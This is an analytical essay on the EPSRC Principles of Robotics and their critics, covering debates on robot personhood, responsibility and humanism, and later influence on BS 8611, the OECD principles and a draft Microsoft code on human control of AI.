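"Liminal" describes this experience well, but it is less useful for describing what robots are. It conflates being alive with having a mind, though a lifeless robot could reason well and a living cabbage doesn't reason at all. It also leaves open what people owe to robots.

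According to Szollosy, Prescott drew on John Locke and Dennett at the panel on electronic persons in July 2017 to propose that a person is a being that has reason and language, can have mental states such as beliefs, can form relationships, is morally responsible for its actions, and is treated as a person by others. None of these criteria requires a body. He also divided the self into physical, social, temporal, conceptual and private parts, which develop at different rates. His team was trying to give a humanoid robot called iCub a physical self, aware of its body and the space around it, and a temporal self, with a sense of its own past and an ability to imagine its future.

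The last criterion for being a person depends on other people, so a robot could fail it because of their prejudice. The criterion of moral responsibility conflicts directly with the Principles, because if only humans are responsible agents, no robot can be a person in Prescott's sense, however well it talks or remembers. Prescott would have to show that a robot could deserve blame, and the work on iCub's sense of body and time does not show this.

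### Bryson's argument from ownership

Bryson argues that nobody should build a robot that is a person, though she does not deny that someone might build one with a mind. People make and own robots, and owning a person is wrong, so in her view designers have a duty not to create robots that are persons. She says she is not proposing to demote person-like robots that already exist.

A critic could accept that owning persons is wrong and conclude that person-like robots should be free. Parents make children without owning them, and societies that once allowed slavery have abolished it. Ownership is a legal status that legislators can change, so Bryson's argument supports either not building such robots or not owning them. In business, a ban on owning them would mostly stop companies from building them, since few would build a robot they could not sell, though a university laboratory might still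 do so.

Bryson has other reasons for not building them. In the Robohub interview *How do we regulate robo morality*, she warned that giving AI ethical status lets its makers and operators escape responsibility, most obviously with weapons. Ponce Del Castillo gave a similar warning about electronic persons. Bryson also asked how children who mostly relate to things they own would learn to be equal partners with a spouse or a colleague. This worry applies even if the robots feel nothing, so it is also relevant to the owner of the robot dog.

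In her article, Bryson says that the Principles do not go as far into the future as her argument about ownership. The drafters wanted to explain present reality to people who might otherwise blame a badly made robot for the damage it did. Yet when a reader of the online version objected, she replied that the "entire point" of the Principles was that it would be unethical to manufacture and market something people had ethical obligations to. The printed rules contain no such prohibition, so the argument is better read as Bryson's own reason for supporting them.

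### Description or policy?

Bryson's more direct answer to Prescott is that the Principles "do not seek to determine what is possible". She says they are policy, advising on how to fit robots into existing law. Rules are often phrased as descriptions. If a school has the rule "Pupils are in their seats by nine", a late pupil has broken the rule, not proved it false. "Robots are products" could similarly mean that people should make and sell robots as they do other products.

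This works for the rule about products, but less well for some of the other sentences. The drafters' statement that robot intelligence is artificial is given as a reason for guaranteeing users the truth, and it can only justify that guarantee if it is true. The 2016 workshop, which Bryson co-organised, also tested the validity of the Principles as statements about what robots are, so Prescott had good grounds for judging the sentences as descriptions.

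Bryson's view of policy also contains a tension. In reply to another reader, she said that the rules are about "the immediate present", which would answer Prescott's complaint about future robots. But in the article she says that policy documents should be hard to change, because they act as a rudder and prevent dithering. If rules written for present machines are hard to change, they are likely to outlast those machines. The drafters could have avoided much of the dispute by writing that robots are tools for now.

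The most serious gap is that a robot might suffer without anyone noticing. Bryson agrees that it may be possible to build suffering into a robot, and says that doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. Brakes can be tested, but there is no agreed test for suffering in a machine, and a designer who wanted to follow her advice would need to know which designs to avoid. Prescott says that ethicists should be pressing roboticists about how they would know this. Bryson's policy therefore depends on research into what robots are, even if the Principles take no position on that question.

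### Can an artefact have a mind?

Bryson calls it incontrovertible that AI is by definition an artefact and that people's authorship of it is a fundamental part of its machine nature. This is true, but a robot's origin does not settle what it can do. The word "artificial" makes origin and ability easy to confuse. An artificial flower is not a flower, but an artificial light does light the room. We have to study intelligence and emotion to find out whether their artificial versions are more like the flower or the light.

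Prescott notes that Dennett considered and rejected the idea that robots cannot be conscious simply because they are artefacts. Prescott thinks Dennett's position contradicts the rule that calls robots manufactured artefacts. It conflicts with the version for general readers, in which the drafters refer to "the illusion of emotions and intent", but not with the wording of the rule itself, which leaves open what an artefact might feel.

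Bryson's position is closer to Dennett's than her remark about artefacts suggests. Prescott cites a 2009 paper in which Bryson proposed that existing robots might already have simple forms of consciousness by some common criteria. She later argued that consciousness alone may not give a robot moral claims on people. She and Prescott therefore agree that machines might have minds of some kind, but disagree about whether rules for roboticists should prepare for that possibility or try to prevent it from mattering.

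### A wider idea of the robot or of the human

Prescott and Szollosy describe the philosophical questions in the special issue as "what is a robot and what is a human?" Prescott's commentary addresses the first question and Szollosy's essay the second. Prescott wants a category of robot that can include machines with psychological capacities, while Szollosy wants the category of human to allow for many changing ways of being human.

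Neither Prescott nor Bryson discusses Szollosy's essay on humanism. To support the point that robots attract wider fears about technology, Prescott cites Szollosy's earlier paper on the fear of robots, but not the essay. Bryson does not mention Szollosy in the version of her article that she put online.

A humanist could accept Prescott's claim. His criteria for a person include reason, language and moral responsibility, the same qualities that humanists have used to set people apart. If a machine passed Descartes's conversation test and met the other criteria, a humanist might accept it as a person without changing the standard, whereas Szollosy would question the standard itself.

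One can also accept Szollosy's claim and think that robots are just tools. The robot doesn't need a mind of its own for the woman to act through it in her daughter's house.

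## Did the Principles fail? Other diagnoses, the votes and later influence

Several of Szollosy's fellow reviewers also thought the Principles needed work, but they did not blame the drafters' idea of the human. If the problems they raised can be fixed in ordinary ways, it is harder to believe that humanism made the Principles fail.

### Law mixed with ethics

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) objects that the drafters confused what the law already requires with what they thought roboticists ought to do. A reader may mistake a legal duty for optional advice and risk punishment by ignoring it. The drafters also missed the chance to ask more of roboticists than the law requires.

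He finds examples in all five rules. Under the rules, roboticists should comply with the law "as far as is practicable", but people cannot normally choose to obey the law only when practicable. A robot that nobody sells is not a product in the legal sense. The rule on attribution refers to "the person" with legal responsibility, although the user, seller and manufacturer may all be liable at once, and the manufacturer is usually a company.

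Müller also cannot tell how far the rule on weapons extends. If it covers only weapons of war, it repeats existing European law, but if it also forbids armed police robots, it goes further than that law. In a note she added to her article in March 2023, Bryson answered that the Principles allow lethal robots in war but not in policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and robots have no selves to defend. But Müller was right to ask, because the rule doesn't mention the police, and officers may also use lethal force to protect other people.

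A careful lawyer could fix all of this without taking a view of human nature. Müller agreed with the general direction of the Principles and wanted to revise them "rather than to start afresh". He was even inclined to move the rule on responsible agents, the most humanist of the five, to the top because he thought it more fundamental than the others.

### What counts as a robot

Another contributor found no definition of "robot" in the Principles that was both clear and flexible. This critic thought the rules dealt fairly well with the technology of their day but would suit later technology less well. For example, it is unclear whether the rule against deceptive design covers a companion chatbot, which has no body but could mislead a lonely person as easily as a robot toy could.

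The drafters could have added a definition of a robot without changing anything they wrote about people. But the critic wanted a definition that allowed for changes in society as well as in technology. This is closer to Szollosy's complaint than anything in Müller, though only the idea of the robot would have to be flexible.

Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, used a diagram of the five rules to argue that the rules overlap, are probably insufficient and do not reflect the real ethical challenges of future research. Editing could remove the overlap, but filling the gaps would take more work, mostly on robots.

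### The robot that works perfectly

Boddington is more interested in what happens after someone puts a robot to work, when people can come to harm even though the robot does its job safely. Elderly hospital patients often become dehydrated, sometimes because they have trouble reaching or holding a drink. She imagines a robot that helps them and never spills anything or scalds anyone. The patients drink more, so some of them wet the bed. Staff fit catheters, and some patients become incontinent, which people rarely recover from when it starts in hospital. Others fall on the way to the toilet.

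It is also less clear whom to blame when a robot replaces a person. If a health care assistant neglects a patient, colleagues may see a failure of diligence, but once a robot has taken over the task, the same failure can look like an equipment problem. Boddington argues that if robots are not responsible, replacing a person with a robot means that the person's responsibilities are either moved to somebody else or overlooked.

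She would add to the Principles that manufacturers should test robots where people will use them and discuss the wider effects with users, and that designers should follow local norms, such as those of a hospital ward, as well as the law. She also doubts that there will always be just one responsible person.

Like Szollosy, Boddington describes action as spread across a system of people and machines, but she still expects people to answer for it. Hospitals try to duplicate responsibilities so that one person catches what another misses. She suggests that such planning may make it unnecessary to settle whether a robot could ever be responsible.

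### Reasons for holding only humans responsible

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) agrees with the Principles that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. She objects that the drafters gave no reasons for this and did not consider which jobs robots should therefore not do.

One of Sharkey's reasons comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. Mammals look after themselves and avoid pain, and they extend this care to their close kin. More complex social relationships and a sense of justice develop from this. A robot doesn't mind if someone removes one of its wheels, so Sharkey sees no basis for it to care about anyone else.

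She also draws on Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who argue that computer systems are always tied to their human designers. A person who holds a door for someone carrying a package deserves some credit, but an automatic door does not.

The argument from attachment is awkward for Szollosy because it supports the rule that robots are not responsible without relying on all of humanism. It places humans among the other mammals, and Sharkey's evidence includes capuchin monkeys that refused to keep cooperating when another monkey got a better treat for the same work. She can therefore give up the sharp humanist line between people and animals and still have a reason for the rule.

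Sharkey also urges caution on the grounds that robots do not understand social situations and that nobody had produced a convincing example of one learning right from wrong. This reason has weakened, because language models can now explain what is wrong with an action in a situation that nobody programmed them to handle. But their explanations don't show that they care about anyone, so the argument from attachment still stands.

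She proposes keeping robots out of roles that require moral decisions about people, such as when to restrain a child or whether to pass on an old person's private information. The drafters could have added this limit without changing their idea of what a human is.

### The votes in Sheffield

At the 2016 workshop, participants voted on fourteen "amendments, additions, or reflections". According to Prescott and Szollosy, nine passed by majority vote. Six had at least 67% in favour and one had 53%, which accounts for only seven of the nine. Several others had between 33% and 47%. Prescott and Szollosy may have left out two results, or some proposals may have passed with less than half the room in favour because others abstained.

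The participants voted unanimously that "the Principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process". They agreed with Szollosy that the text was unsatisfactory, but they could support amending it for any of the reasons their fellow reviewers had given. Even Bryson had allowed for changes, provided that any new policy had at least as much investment from government and experts.

An inclusive process could also have met part of Szollosy's demand. The people at the 2010 meeting were mostly academics, but their rules would affect everyone who lived or worked with robots. If care workers and disabled people had helped revise the rules, the new version would have drawn on many ways of being human, even if it included no theory about them.

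### What survived

EPSRC seems never to have made the revision. The version printed in 2017 has only minor corrections, and in her 2023 note Bryson still dated the Principles to 2011 and mentioned no later version. That is a poor record for a "living document", and Szollosy's first premise is correct to that extent.

The ideas in the Principles had more success than the document itself. In April 2016, the month of the workshop, the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Robohub's *What's new in robotics this week* quotes its opening principles: nobody should design a robot mainly as a weapon against people, "humans, not robots, are the responsible agents", and people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. Their wording is very close to that of three of the five EPSRC rules.

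The two documents were directly linked. Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* explains that Winfield joined the working group that proposed the draft standard. Bryson noted that the published version also lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating things as if they were human) among the hazards of robots.

BS 8611 counts against Szollosy's second premise because it kept the sentence about responsible agents, which is the best evidence of humanism in the Principles. If that idea had made the Principles unusable, a group writing practical guidance would have had good reason to drop it.

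Some of this influence came through the drafters' own efforts. Winfield also presented the Principles to a parliamentary inquiry, in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield*. Outside the group, a writer who had studied the commercial use of robots for many years found that her own guidelines "most closely match" the Principles, in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023).

The belief that only humans are responsible has also lasted. IIIA-CSIC's *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* describes the work of experts in robotics, philosophy and other fields who met in Germany in September 2023. They too assigned responsibility to humans, not machines, though they may not have taken this view from the Principles.

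A more ordinary explanation for the text's neglect is that nobody had the job of maintaining it. EPSRC funds research and does not regulate robots. Bryson wanted the Principles to become firmer policy or even law, but wrote in 2016 that she had "yet to discover the process" for doing this.

### The OECD's five principles

Bryson makes a larger claim for the Principles in her 2023 note. She says Britain introduced "these same five principles" in 2011, eight years before the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles for AI. The G20, which includes China, endorsed the OECD's five principles in 2019, the year they were adopted.

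| The Principles, 2011 | The OECD's principles, 2019 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No robots designed mainly to kill or harm, except for national security | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | A general aim replaces the rule on weapons |
| Humans are responsible agents; robots should comply with law and rights | Human-centred values and fairness | Adds equality, diversity and labour rights |
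| Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Robustness, security and safety | Covers the whole life of a system |
| No deceptive design; machine nature should be transparent | Transparency and explainability | Adds ways for people to challenge a system's results |
| Someone has legal responsibility for each robot | Accountability | Responsibility depends on each party's role |

Four of the five principles match fairly well, although the OECD put transparency before safety. The exception is the rule on weapons. Bryson acknowledges the change and explains that the OECD made explicit what the British drafters had implied, that technology should contribute to human wellbeing. A ban on most killer robots and a commitment to wellbeing are different principles, so "the same five" is an exaggeration.

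The resemblance does not prove that the OECD borrowed from the Principles. Any committee that started from product safety, privacy and human rights law might have produced a similar list, and Bryson, who co-wrote the Principles, has a reason to see their influence in the OECD's.

The OECD's text is a more useful test of what needed fixing in the Principles. It defines an AI system and makes "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in a system's lifecycle, accountable according to their roles. This avoids the assumption of a single responsible person that Müller and Boddington questioned. The OECD has also kept the text up to date, amending it in 2024. It did all this while appealing to human dignity and autonomy, without adopting a posthumanist idea of the human.

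Szollosy could point out that the OECD left out the Principles' statements about what robots and humans are, and perhaps the Principles would have aged better without them. But that would support saying less about human nature, whereas he wanted the drafters to begin with a better account of it.

### Microsoft's humanist code

Humanism has since become a selling point. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The 37-page draft should guide the development of the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It aims to ensure that humans keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the draft to Reuters as a kind of constitution for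 future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defended the word "humanist", argued that AI must always remain subordinate to humanity, and praised the humanist tradition's "enduring power to preserve human dignity". In 2017, Szollosy had called that tradition's idea of the human obsolete.

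His essay is nine years older than the draft code, but his argument gives a reason to be wary of the phrase "human control". Only particular people, not humanity as a whole, can shut down a model, and a company, its customers and a government may want different things from it. Anyone who writes a rule about human control therefore has to decide which humans will exercise it. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, asks "what kind of AI does the world really want?", but people are unlikely to agree on one answer.

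Suleyman's humanism, though, is mainly about putting people's interests and authority before those of machines. It doesn't require people to be all alike or perfectly rational. Someone could agree with Szollosy that human beings are plural and contingent and still want a person to be able to turn the machine off.

Microsoft has also departed from the Principles on who the rules are for, a difference that has nothing to do with human nature. The 2010 drafters wrote rules for roboticists because they thought it made no sense to give rules to robots. Suleyman presents Microsoft's draft as a constitution for the models themselves, and its emphasis on human control is close to Asimov's law of obedience. The 2010 drafters did not foresee that AI models would follow written instructions well enough for a company to write them a code of conduct.
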